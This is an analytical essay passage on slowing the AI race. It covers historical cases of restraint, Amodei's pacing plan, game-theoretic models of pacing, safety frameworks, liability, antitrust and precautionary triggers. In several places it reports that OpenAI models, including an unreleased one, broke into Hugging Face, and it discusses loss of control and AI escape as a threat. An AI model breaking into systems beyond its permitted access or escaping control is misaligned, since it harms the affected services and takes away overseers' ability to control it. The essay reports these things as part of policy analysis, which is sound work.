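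Robert McNamara, the defense secretary for most of this buildup, said in 1967 that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. Better information may still have limited the buildup somewhat, since he turned down Air Force requests for far more missiles. American planners also had a reason to keep building, because they had to plan for the Soviet force of five years later. The Soviet force grew roughly tenfold between 1961 and 1964. It is hard to say how much of that growth was a response to the American missiles, but if much of it was, the false alarm helped create the kind of threat that had been predicted.

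### Codes that nobody can break yet

Quantum computers use quantum physics to solve certain problems very quickly. A large enough one could break much of the encryption that protects bank transfers, medical records and state secrets, but none that large exists. GAO's *Future of Cybersecurity* reported in November 2024 that some experts expected one in 10 to 20 years. In March 2026 Google advised everyone to be ready by 2029, according to Semafor's *Cryptography must prepare for quantum computing, Google warns*.

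Spies can copy encrypted data now and store it until a quantum computer can decrypt it. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, believes that adversaries already do this, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. Storage is cheap, so the practice makes sense even for a government that thinks such a computer may never work.

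Defenders therefore have to act early too. The mathematician Michele Mosca adds the number of years the data must stay secret to the number of years it takes to switch to safer encryption. If the total is greater than the number of years until someone can break the present encryption, some data is already going to leak. A hospital that needs 25 years of secrecy and five years to switch is too late to protect everything unless the machine is at least 30 years away, which is later than any date in the GAO's range.

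President Trump's June 2026 order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026), cites this stored data as a reason to move quickly. It directs federal agencies to move their most important systems to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist both quantum and ordinary computers. Agencies must make the change by the end of 2030 for the exchange of secret keys and by the end of 2031 for digital signatures. The earlier target was 2035, as the law firm Skadden (2026) notes. The European Union wants its high-risk uses to switch by 2030, while Britain allows until 2035.

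Governments can disagree by five years about the deadline because each one that switches protects its own secrets, whatever the others do. Slowing down in a race, by contrast, doesn't benefit a government that does it alone. Some coordination still makes the switch smoother. In November 2026 the Bank of England warned that incompatible plans could disrupt payments between countries, according to Eurasia Review's *When AI Accelerates Mathematics, Can Global Digital Trust Keep Up?*.

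Acting early also means choosing a remedy before anyone knows how good it is. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an AI-assisted attack that seriously weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. On November 30 the company published a theoretical quantum attack on the kind of mathematics behind two of the new US standards. Outside cryptographers found that it posed no practical threat at the sizes people use. They advised everyone to keep switching to the new standards, because a much smaller quantum computer would be enough to break older methods such as RSA. They also advised building systems whose encryption is easy to replace.

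In a joint statement that OpenAI published on December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards. By then The New York Times had reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. Heise's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* adds that the agency wanted any further work left to small teams that coordinate closely with it. A senior British official called the discovery new and valid.

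In their statement, the companies do not mention the request or announce a pause. They argue that "slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries". Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report, treats this as apparent confirmation that the tests continue.

The French made much the same argument in 1939, but it is stronger here because two companies had just found weaknesses independently. Unlike the French, both companies kept their methods to themselves. They also restricted access to the findings, told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose. Szilard had wanted something close to this, but it was easier to arrange between two firms under one government than among laboratories in four countries.

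More research can give defenders an early warning, but this helps only if they replace the weak encryption before an attacker finds the same flaw. The two companies reacted quickly, moving their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027. Hospitals and power companies will probably take much longer. The NSA's motive is unclear, since an agency that breaks codes could want to keep a weakness secret for its own use as well as for safety.

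### The ban on blinding lasers

By the early 1990s several armies were developing lasers that could permanently blind a soldier several kilometers away. Some were no bigger than a rifle and about to enter large-scale production, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament group. Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* reported that a sales brochure promising to "injure or dizzy" enemy eyes suggested the weapons would soon spread.

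Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding laser weapons in 1973, more than 20 years before many of them existed. The International Committee of the Red Cross later campaigned for a ban too. Its president, Cornelio Sommaruga, told Inter Press Service in 1995 that there was still time to act but that "tomorrow it may be too late". There were already unconfirmed reports that armies had used such lasers in the Iran–Iraq war and in the former Yugoslavia.

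States agreed to ban blinding laser weapons in Vienna on October 13, 1995. According to a 2014 memo by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, governments expected to oppose the ban stayed silent. The United States had changed its policy a few weeks earlier. The ban took effect in July 1998, and the Red Cross called it the first since 1868 to outlaw a weapon before anyone had deployed it on the battlefield, according to the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998).

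The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) is a very limited ban. It covers only lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. Armies may still use lasers to measure distance, guide bombs or dazzle an enemy temporarily, as long as they take feasible precautions against blinding anyone permanently. They may even develop and stockpile the banned lasers. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the protocol has no inspections or sanctions.

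No army is known to have used blinding lasers on a large scale since the ban. It is hard to say how much the ban contributed, because an army that can see a soldier well enough to blind him can usually shoot him instead. But the ban came just as companies were preparing to sell the weapons. It gave governments that were unsure about them a good reason not to buy, without anyone having to settle exactly how many people the lasers would have blinded.

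### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand, and life uses mostly one of them. Natural proteins are made of left-handed parts, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. Chemists can already make some of the opposite forms, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Some biologists hoped to build a whole mirror bacterium.

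In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against making mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. An immune system recognizes microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so it might not detect a mirror bacterium until too late. The viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either. It could then spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. The scientists thought such a cell was at least ten years away. They asked laboratories not to make one, and funders not to pay for one, unless new evidence showed it would be safe.

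Most food in nature has the wrong handedness for a mirror bacterium, so it might starve. In response to this objection, the scientists said that some nutrients have no handedness, and that biologists might engineer a mirror bacterium to live on ordinary sugar. Nobody can safely test this by building one and releasing it, so the decisive evidence could come too late, as it could with a loss of control over AI.

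Several of the people who gave the warning had something to lose by it. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had been working toward a mirror cell and gave it up. In 2025 scientists met in Paris and Manchester to discuss limits, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium, but none of this binds any government. Researchers also disagree about how far short of a living cell to stop. A mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, would greatly help in producing drugs but would also be a large step toward a mirror bacterium.

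### Why people held back in some cases

Expected advantage, the number of actors, the ease of checking and the clarity of the harm could each explain why some of these people held back and others raced:

| Case | Expected advantage | Who had to hold back | Could they check on each other? | How clear was the harm? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | could decide the war | two teams at first, then several governments | not in wartime | clear if a bomb worked, which many doubted | race |
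| Missile gap | could make a first strike possible | two governments | poorly, until satellites | very clear | race |
| Codebreaking | access to rivals' secrets | an unknown number of states and firms | hardly at all | clear | spies store data, defenders switch codes |
| Blinding lasers | small | dozens of governments | no inspections | very clear | ban, apparently kept |
| Mirror life | small and distant | a few laboratories | partly, through funders and journals | severe but unproven | voluntary restraint so far |

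The advantage countries expected from a capability fits the outcomes best. They raced for capabilities they thought could decide a war and held back on those they thought were worth little. This also explains how the laser ban could do without inspections. In the RAND model, a country that values the gain from racing at 1 and the harm at 10 can hold back even if it thinks its rival is only just over 10 percent likely to do the same. When countries have so little to gain by cheating, weak checks may be enough.

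The number of actors matters less than one might expect. Secrecy failed in 1939 even though only two teams were doing the crucial experiment, and what the French believed about the number of their rivals did more to undermine it than the actual number. Dozens of governments, by contrast, accepted the laser ban. Being able to check what others were doing seems to have been neither necessary nor sufficient for restraint. Governments accepted the laser ban although nobody could inspect stockpiles, and the United States kept building missiles after it could count the Soviet ones.

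How clear the harm was does not separate the cases well either. Everyone understood what a nuclear missile would do, and that was why each side wanted its own. Who would suffer may matter more. A mirror bacterium would threaten the people who made it as much as anyone else, so a government has little use for one as a weapon. The atomic bomb threatened only the enemies of the United States in 1945, and it threatened Americans too once a rival had one.

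The United States finished the atomic bomb after learning that Germany had none, and filled its missile silos after learning that the missile gap did not exist. By then, the original fears had led it to set up factories, budgets and organizations that could serve a new purpose. In the two cases of restraint, people acted before such interests had developed around the technology.

### How much five cases can prove

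These cases are only weak evidence that a small expected advantage leads to restraint, because they are a handful of famous episodes that were not chosen at random. Even if restraint held in only half of all cases with a small expected advantage, two such cases would both end in restraint a quarter of the time. Neither lasers nor mirror life had a large industry behind it, which explains the outcomes just as well as the small advantage does. The outcome for mirror life is also far from settled after two years.

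At The Hague in 1899, many of the great powers promised not to use shells whose only purpose was to spread poison gas. The harm was clear and armies had not yet used such shells, much as with lasers in 1995. In April 1915 Germany released chlorine from cylinders, which the wording did not cover, and both sides were soon firing gas shells as well. The promise held only until an army in a desperate war thought gas might help it win, a test the laser ban has never faced.

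The advantage expected from AGI is much closer to that expected from the bomb than from lasers or mirror life, and AGI also promises commercial profits, which the bomb never did. A company that has borrowed to build data centers cannot stop as easily as Adamala, who could abandon a research project and work on something else.

AI also differs from the bomb in a way that favors caution. If the people who fear a loss of control are right, an AI that escapes would threaten its makers too, as a mirror bacterium would. But this will restrain leaders only if they believe it, and the missile gap dispute is a poor guide to how they might come to agree. Analysts settled that dispute by counting launchers in photographs. Satellite photographs can also show where large data centers are, but not whether people can control the AI inside them.

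## How rival firms could slow down together

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) calls for pacing, which means slowing capability gains, without halting them permanently, so that safety work can keep up. The first step of its plan is to have outsiders work in AI companies' offices, where they could see how the companies train their AI, which satellites cannot show.

In July, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement about the automation of AI research. They said that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to slow the whole field on purpose. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Fist and Khan report in *Should we pace AI self improvement* that OpenAI and Anthropic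 both endorsed the statement.

A firm that would gladly slow down with its rivals may still do better by racing if it expects them to race. The employees described this problem. According to The AI Daily Brief, the most common complaint was that they were asking the government to stop work they could stop themselves. That complaint overlooks the firm's incentive to race.

### Amodei's three steps

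Amodei thought in 2023 that a pause made little sense, because researchers could learn little about dangerous models from the weak ones of the time. He now thinks that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if companies spend the time on safety. He says he changed his mind because AI has begun to speed up the development of its own successors and because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

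The first step is for each frontier developer to give outside experts, called "embedded evaluators", roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic planned to give them desks, badges, laptops and permissions similar to those of its own risk assessors, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. The evaluators would check that the company does what it says, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else.

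In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Amodei thinks a law covering every American frontier developer would work best, because it would also bind unwilling companies. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, because laws take time. In the third step, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

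*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the heads of the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Three of their replies, described in *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026), supported different measures. Altman accepted embedded evaluators for OpenAI. Musk wrote "Dario is right" and repeated his idea that competitors should examine one another's models before release. Hassabis linked the plan to a standards body he had proposed in July, which would also test models before release.

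Musk added that research was unlikely to slow down, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This is much weaker than Amodei's proposal. At least one of the models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, so a model can do harm without being released. Musk also gave up little by offering his support, and Anthropic is a major customer for his data centers.

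### What the companies have done since

In a sequel published on November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles for a law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes them in more detail:

- companies would assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally;
- independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones;
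- every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators;
- companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors;
- companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

Anthropic has adopted weaker versions of some of these. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), it promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and that wait could get longer. Suppose a company needs 180 days to develop each generation of models and can do nothing useful while it waits. A 14-day wait would slow it by 7 percent, and a wait of 60 to 90 days by 25 to 33 percent. Any useful work during the wait would reduce the slowdown.

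Two of Anthropic's other steps are more concrete. Since mid-October, six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, have had access similar to employees'. Anthropic is also delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, to improve security and alignment. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, an Italian news report, says the company has found more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. It also notes that Anthropic, like its rivals, kept announcing more powerful models after September.

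OpenAI has paused work more than once. Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced it to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work, at what it calls a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). A pause that sets a firm back against its rivals is better evidence of sincerity than a statement, but OpenAI is the only source for how much the September pause set it back.

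OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's sequel. In it, Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough to pass each of a series of capability thresholds. The first test would mainly concern whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and will publish its own progress on that measure.

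Developers already track perplexity, which is an advantage. But the number depends on the test text, and a model can become much better at acting on its own without becoming much better at predicting text. Altman calls the proposal "a high-level idea". OpenAI has not settled on thresholds, and its rivals have not agreed to any. OpenAI also complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards.

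### A race against a moving safety line

Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia University wrote their September 2026 model in response to Amodei's first essay. They ask when two firms that care only about profit would pace themselves without government involvement.

Each firm can develop AI at any speed from 0 to 1 and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, which is less than 1. It sets the safety line, the highest level of capability that people know how to handle. There is no risk while the more advanced firm is at or below this line. Above it, there is a hazard, a chance of disaster at each moment, which can grow as that firm moves further past the line. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm caused it.

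A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls by a smaller amount when its rival's capability rises equally. Both firms therefore earn more if they advance together. This gives them a reason to race even when they are equally capable, although the hazard is a reason not to.

In the pacing strategy, two firms that are both on the safety line advance as fast as the line does. If one firm is ahead, the other develops at full speed until it catches up. A leader on the line advances only as fast as the line, and a leader slightly above it pauses until the line or its rival catches up. Sometimes the leader does better by racing a little further before it pauses. If safety is too far behind, the leader would lose too much by waiting, so it races forever.

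### When joint pacing is worth more than joint racing

Because the hazard changes during a race, Fudenberg and Koh convert it into an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the safety line worth the same amount. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows from its own progress at full speed, and β the rate at which it shrinks from its rival's. Two firms that start level on the safety line do at least as well by pacing as by racing if:

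effective hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the extra profit growth that both firms get from racing instead of pacing. The condition therefore compares this extra growth with the chance that racing ends their profits.

One of the paper's numerical cases can be restated in yearly rates by assuming that a firm discounts future profit by 10 percent a year. In this case, safety advances at half the maximum speed of AI. Each firm's profit grows by 3.3 percent a year if both race and 1.7 percent if both pace, but racing carries an effective hazard of 3 percent a year. Joint pacing is worth 12 times a firm's current yearly profit and joint racing only 10.3 times, because the hazard outweighs the extra growth from racing, which is about 1.7 points a year.

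With the same growth rates, the hazard determines which of these two courses is stable:

| Effective hazard per year | Stable course | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| below 1.7% | only racing | either firm gains by abandoning joint pacing |
| 1.7% to 3.3% | racing or pacing | each firm does best to do what it expects of the other |
| above 3.3% | only pacing | a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival never will |

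The upper limit is higher because a leader gives up more profit when it slows down alone. In this example, its profit doesn't grow if it keeps to the safety line while its rival races, compared with 3.3 percent growth if it races too. It slows down only if the hazard it avoids is greater than the growth it gives up.

The numerical case falls in the middle range, where the firms face a coordination game. Fudenberg and Koh consider a firm that is slightly ahead, on the safety line, and faces a rival that will always race. If the firm slows down until the rival catches up and then races again, its expected profit is about 1.5 percent lower than if it had raced at once. If the rival will pace once it has caught up, the same slowdown raises the firm's expected profit. A small difference in expected profit can therefore decide whether a race starts.

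Faster safety research makes pacing more attractive. Suppose the hazard is a constant 3 percent whenever AI is above the line. If safety advances at three-quarters of AI's maximum speed instead of half, the two limits fall to 0.8 and 1.7 percent. The hazard exceeds both, so only pacing is stable. When the hazard grows with the gap, more patient firms also pace more readily, because they give more weight to the greater danger later in the race.

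The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model know exactly where the safety line is. Real companies would probably find pacing harder, because cooperation collapsed in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments when people did not know where the danger began. The model also assumes that safety research continues at the same speed whatever the firms do, while Amodei hopes firms will use a pause to do more of it. Finally, the model counts only the firms' own lost profits as a cost of disaster. A firm that also cared about everyone else would pace at a lower hazard.

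AI companies may no longer be near the line. If their existing models are already above it, those models would stay dangerous during a pause until safety catches up, and the case for pacing would depend on how long that takes. Amodei's estimate that a year or two would help a great deal assumes that the gap is still small.

### Why hidden models make pacing harder

Fudenberg and Koh account for companies' unreleased internal models by assuming a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. The capability produces profits and risk only once it is deployed, which is also when the rival learns of it, so a firm that exceeds the joint pace keeps part of the benefit even if its rival then races forever.

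The firms can tolerate a much longer lag when the danger is greater. In the yearly example, with a constant hazard above the line, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a limit of about 18 years if the hazard is 3 percent and two and a half years if it is 2 percent. The limit shrinks to zero as the hazard falls to 1.7 percent. Above the upper threshold of 3.3 percent, firms can sustain joint pacing however long the lag is. If AI improves faster than in this slow-moving example, all the time limits shorten in proportion.

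Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators to shorten the lag, which supports Amodei's first step. But evaluators who report only to the company they work in would not help a rival decide whether to keep pacing. Somebody has to tell the rival how advanced the company's internal models are, even if the evaluators keep the methods secret. Musk's suggestion that companies keep researching but hold back the results could undermine a joint slowdown, because it would lengthen the lag.

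### Why danger restrains this race but not Tan's

In Tan's model, a worse catastrophe never makes a firm more careful, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's, a higher hazard can lead racing firms to slow down together. Both results hold within their own models, which differ in whether one firm's restraint lowers the risk.

In Tan's model, a player faces the same chance of catastrophe whether it deploys or waits. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the hazard depends on the more advanced firm's capability. When the leader pauses, the frontier stops advancing and the danger falls for both firms, at least until the rival catches up, so the size of the danger affects the leader's decision.

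A firm that is only level with its rival has no such influence. If the rival races, the frontier moves at full speed whether or not the firm slows down, so slowing down alone costs the firm profit and prevents nothing. The firm is then in much the same position as Tan's player. Pacing is still possible when the firms are level, but only because the rival may respond in kind.

The rewards also differ. In Tan's model, the first firm to deploy takes nearly all the reward, which ends the race. In Fudenberg and Koh's, the follower keeps earning and can catch up, so a firm can tolerate falling slightly behind. Tan also notes that players in RAND's model can still choose whether to race, while those in Tan's are already racing and assume their rival will speed up.

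AI companies today seem closer to Fudenberg and Koh's firms, since they release one model after another and still earn money when they are behind. A company that believed its next model could improve itself without human help, and that no rival would ever catch up, would think it was in Tan's game. Pacing is therefore probably easier to arrange before any company believes it is about to win.

### Safety frameworks as conditional commitments

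The companies already have safety frameworks that set out when they will hold back. Each framework lists the capabilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards the model would then need. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covered biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. A model reached the "High" threshold if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI then required safeguards before release. If a model could open up entirely new routes, it reached the "Critical" threshold, and OpenAI also required safeguards during development.

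OpenAI also reserved the right to relax these requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risk had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures could depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones.

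Such clauses are conditional commitments, promises to act in a certain way if others do the same. They protect a careful company from losing its market to a careless one. They may also discourage carelessness a little, since a rival that drops its safeguards can expect others to follow. But one careless company is enough to release all the others from their promises. If a company has four rivals and each has an independent 90 percent chance of keeping good safeguards, there is a 34 percent chance that at least one will not.

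A company's default when it cannot tell how its rivals behave matters just as much. OpenAI's clause keeps its safeguards in place until there is evidence that a rival lacks them. Anthropic's current policy commits it to delaying a model to match its competitors only if there is strong evidence that all of them have contained the risk. If the evidence is unclear, OpenAI must still keep its safeguards, whereas Anthropic has promised only to consider a pause. If two companies each waited for strong evidence of the other's restraint, neither might ever slow down, even though both kept their promises.

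The company also judges for itself whether its rivals' safeguards are comparable, and it benefits from deciding that they are not. Embedded evaluators could make that judgment more credible, provided they had seen inside both the company and its rivals.

Frameworks can still spread by imitation. Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and says recruits help drive it. He asks people who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, which he says makes those companies more interested in the practice. He admits that this method works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the influence isn't worth the acceleration, because Anthropic's standards are still far too low and a company could also set an example from second place.

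### Liability and prize-sharing

Tan's two remedies change the payoffs, so they could restrain even a firm that expects its rival to deploy. In the earlier example, where a catastrophe costs each player 100, a firm that expects its rival to deploy will do so first once AGI is worth 12.5, while someone deciding for both players would wait until it was worth 62.5. Several combinations of liability and sharing would change the firm's decision:

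| What the firm that deploys must pay after a catastrophe | Share of AGI's value that goes to the other firm | Value at which a firm deploys |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0% | 12.5 |
| 50 | 0% | 25 |
| 200 | 0% | 62.5 |
| nothing | 40% | 62.5 |
| 100 | 20% | 62.5 |

The payment of 200 equals the two players' combined loss, which is the liability Tan calculates. It works because only the firm that deploys pays, so the payment does not cancel out.

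Damages may be impossible to collect in full, because a company cannot pay more than it owns and a large enough catastrophe might leave no court to order payment. Tan thinks liability would still deter a company beforehand, because the company cannot know whether a failure will be survivable. That is true of smaller disasters, but a company that can lose only 50 will deploy at 25, however much it would legally owe. Required insurance or fines for unsafe conduct would help, since the company would pay before any disaster.

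Existing American law is also milder than the example. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they comply with a new AI law. Under that rule, a company that took reasonable care and still caused a catastrophe would owe nothing. Amodei and Mowshowitz agree that liability without regulation is not enough.

Prize-sharing avoids the problem of bankruptcy, because the winner pays when it has plenty of money. One form is a windfall clause, a promise to give away part of any enormous profit. A company powerful enough to dominate every market, though, might also be powerful enough to break that promise. Smaller transfers that start now, such as exchanges of shares between rivals, would be easier to enforce. But competitors that own part of each other, or pool their profits, have less reason to compete, which is what antitrust law is meant to prevent.

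### Antitrust law

The same law could make a joint slowdown illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and American courts usually treat a deal among competitors to limit output as illegal whatever its purpose. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's defense that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. Companies that agreed to postpone better models could expect courts to reject a safety defense too. Felstead (2026) raised this problem in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* in June, after Anthropic had suggested a coordinated and verified pause. Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination would need the government's help.

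Much of his plan does not need an exemption. Any company can admit evaluators, delay its own model or publish safety rules. Companies can also lobby together for a law that slows all of them down, and obeying such a law is not a conspiracy. Sharing test methods or warnings about security flaws is much less risky than agreeing on release dates. A joint limit on speed carries the greatest legal risk, and it is the one thing companies cannot achieve separately.

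Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. They have reason to be suspicious, since executives who meet to discuss the speed of development could also discuss prices or agree not to hire each other's staff. But fear of prosecution can stop companies from cooperating even if it is exaggerated, so some legal clarity would be useful. The Justice Department can already tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan. If it approved only discussions about training above a stated capability, and officials attended them, companies would have much less opportunity for abuse than under a general exemption.

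### Whether pacing protects the leading companies

*Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argues that Amodei's plan would create a cartel of established companies because newcomers could not afford to comply with the rules. The policy analyst Adam Thierer raised a similar objection to the employees' statement in July. Karpf agrees with Amodei that the unrestrained race is dangerous, but does not think an industry should regulate itself, especially with the winning company in charge.

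The cost of compliance is a concern. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture, a consulting firm, $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is $200 million a year, which a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford but most start-ups cannot. The article also questions METR's independence. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but one of its funders is Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. A public body that chose the evaluators and charged companies according to their size would largely address both objections.

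Whether a slowdown helps the leading company depends on how it works. Suppose one company is six months ahead of another and a rule makes both develop at half speed. The second company then needs a year to reach where the first is today, so the rule has doubled the lead. Amodei may have something like this in mind when he says that companies need not lose their commercial advantage under coordinated pacing.

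A ceiling on capability has the opposite effect. The leader must stop when it reaches the ceiling, while firms below it can keep going at full speed, as the follower does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when anyone develops AI above a specified level. Anthropic would lose its lead under such a rule, so supporting a strict ceiling would be better evidence of its good faith than supporting a general slowdown.

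## What governments can agree on while they disagree about the risk

An American law capping AI capability would not stop a Chinese developer from exceeding the cap. An international cap would need agreement among governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is. Environmental negotiators had a similar problem in the 1990s, when nobody could yet prove how much harm some kinds of pollution would do. They turned to the precautionary principle, the idea that governments may act to prevent a serious harm before scientists have established that it will occur.

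### Weak and strong precaution

In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments accepted a weak form of the precautionary principle. They agreed that where damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This rules out one excuse for doing nothing, but it doesn't require any particular action. For AI, it would support fairly cheap steps such as outside testing and accident reports, which even a government that thinks AI is probably safe could accept.

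In 1998, a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners who met at Wingspread, a conference center in Wisconsin, proposed a strong form of the precautionary principle. They wanted whoever proposes a risky activity to bear the burden of proof. Under this rule, an AI company would have to show that a model was safe before building it. Governments already apply a similar rule to new medicines, but a drug company can start by testing on a few volunteers, and nobody knows how to test superintelligence on a small scale.

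Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, objected in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear* that precautions carry risks too, so the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including the precautions. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. Slower AI could delay new medicines or let a careless rival get ahead, so a president who feared a Chinese lead could cite the strong form as a reason to go faster. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to provide clear guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

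The objection has little force against the weak form, which already takes costs into account. Sunstein also accepts a version limited to catastrophes. If the worst outcome would be catastrophic and nobody can reliably estimate its probability, he thinks governments should pay for a margin of safety, after considering its cost and whether it could itself cause a catastrophe.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner set stricter conditions in 2006. He argued that people should choose by the worst case only if they cannot estimate the probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious choice guarantees, and would find the worst result of the other choices unacceptable. Someone who hopes AI will cure most diseases does care about those gains, so they don't meet the second condition. A country also has no safe choice if holding back alone could leave it at the mercy of a rival. That danger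 largely disappears if everyone holds back, so the catastrophe version supports joint restraint better than restraint by one country.

### How much agreement each arrangement needs

Governments can take precautions together without agreeing on everything:

| Arrangement | What governments must agree on | What they can still disagree about |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience at home | nothing | everything |
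| A channel for reporting accidents | which accidents to report | how dangerous AI is in general |
| Rules that mark military AI | that secret military AI makes both sides less safe | whether people could lose control of AI |
| Slowing down after a trigger | which event counts, and who decides that it has happened | whether it will ever happen |
| A ban until there is consensus | that the danger justifies giving something up now | exactly how large the danger is |

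### Triggers fixed in advance

A trigger is an event that governments agree beforehand will require a certain response. Suppose slowing down would cost each of two governments 10 and would prevent a loss of 100 if AI turned out to be dangerous. One government puts the chance of danger at 5 percent and the other at 50 percent. They can expect to gain or lose the following:

| | Government that sees a 5% danger | Government that sees a 50% danger |
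|---|---|---|
| Both slow down now | −5 | 40 |
| Both slow down only if the danger appears | 4.5 | 45 |

The less worried government refuses to slow down now, but it gains from a deal to slow down only if agreed conditions are met, because it doubts they ever will be.

This assumes a perfect trigger. The worried government would rather slow down at once than rely on a trigger that caught less than about 89 percent of real dangers. The other government would worry more about false alarms, and would reject the deal if the trigger went off in more than 47 percent of cases where AI was safe. For a government that saw only a 1 percent chance of danger, that limit would be 9 percent. The governments would therefore have to bargain over how sensitive the trigger should be.

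They would also have to decide who judges. A company or country that would lose its lead by slowing down has a motive to deny that anything has happened. Firms' own safety frameworks have the same weakness. Suppose instead that five experts decide, and each independently has a 70 percent chance of recognizing a real danger and a 10 percent chance of raising a false alarm. If one vote is enough, the panel will catch almost every danger but raise a false alarm 41 percent of the time. If three must agree, it will catch 84 percent of dangers and raise a false alarm 1 percent of the time. If all five must agree, it will catch only 17 percent of dangers, so giving each government a veto could make a trigger nearly useless.

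Governments have less to judge when an agreement is triggered by a simple event. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, people argued over what it meant, but hardly anyone denied that it had happened. If governments had agreed in 2025 to limit training for six months after any such break-in, they would not have had to settle what the break-in showed about superintelligence. A public trigger also helps create common knowledge, because each government knows that the others have seen it.

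*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British policy institute Chatham House, recommends that governments agree on such "red lines" in advance. It also recommends that each government prepare emergency powers that take effect automatically under conditions it has already defined, with courts and legislatures able to check their use.

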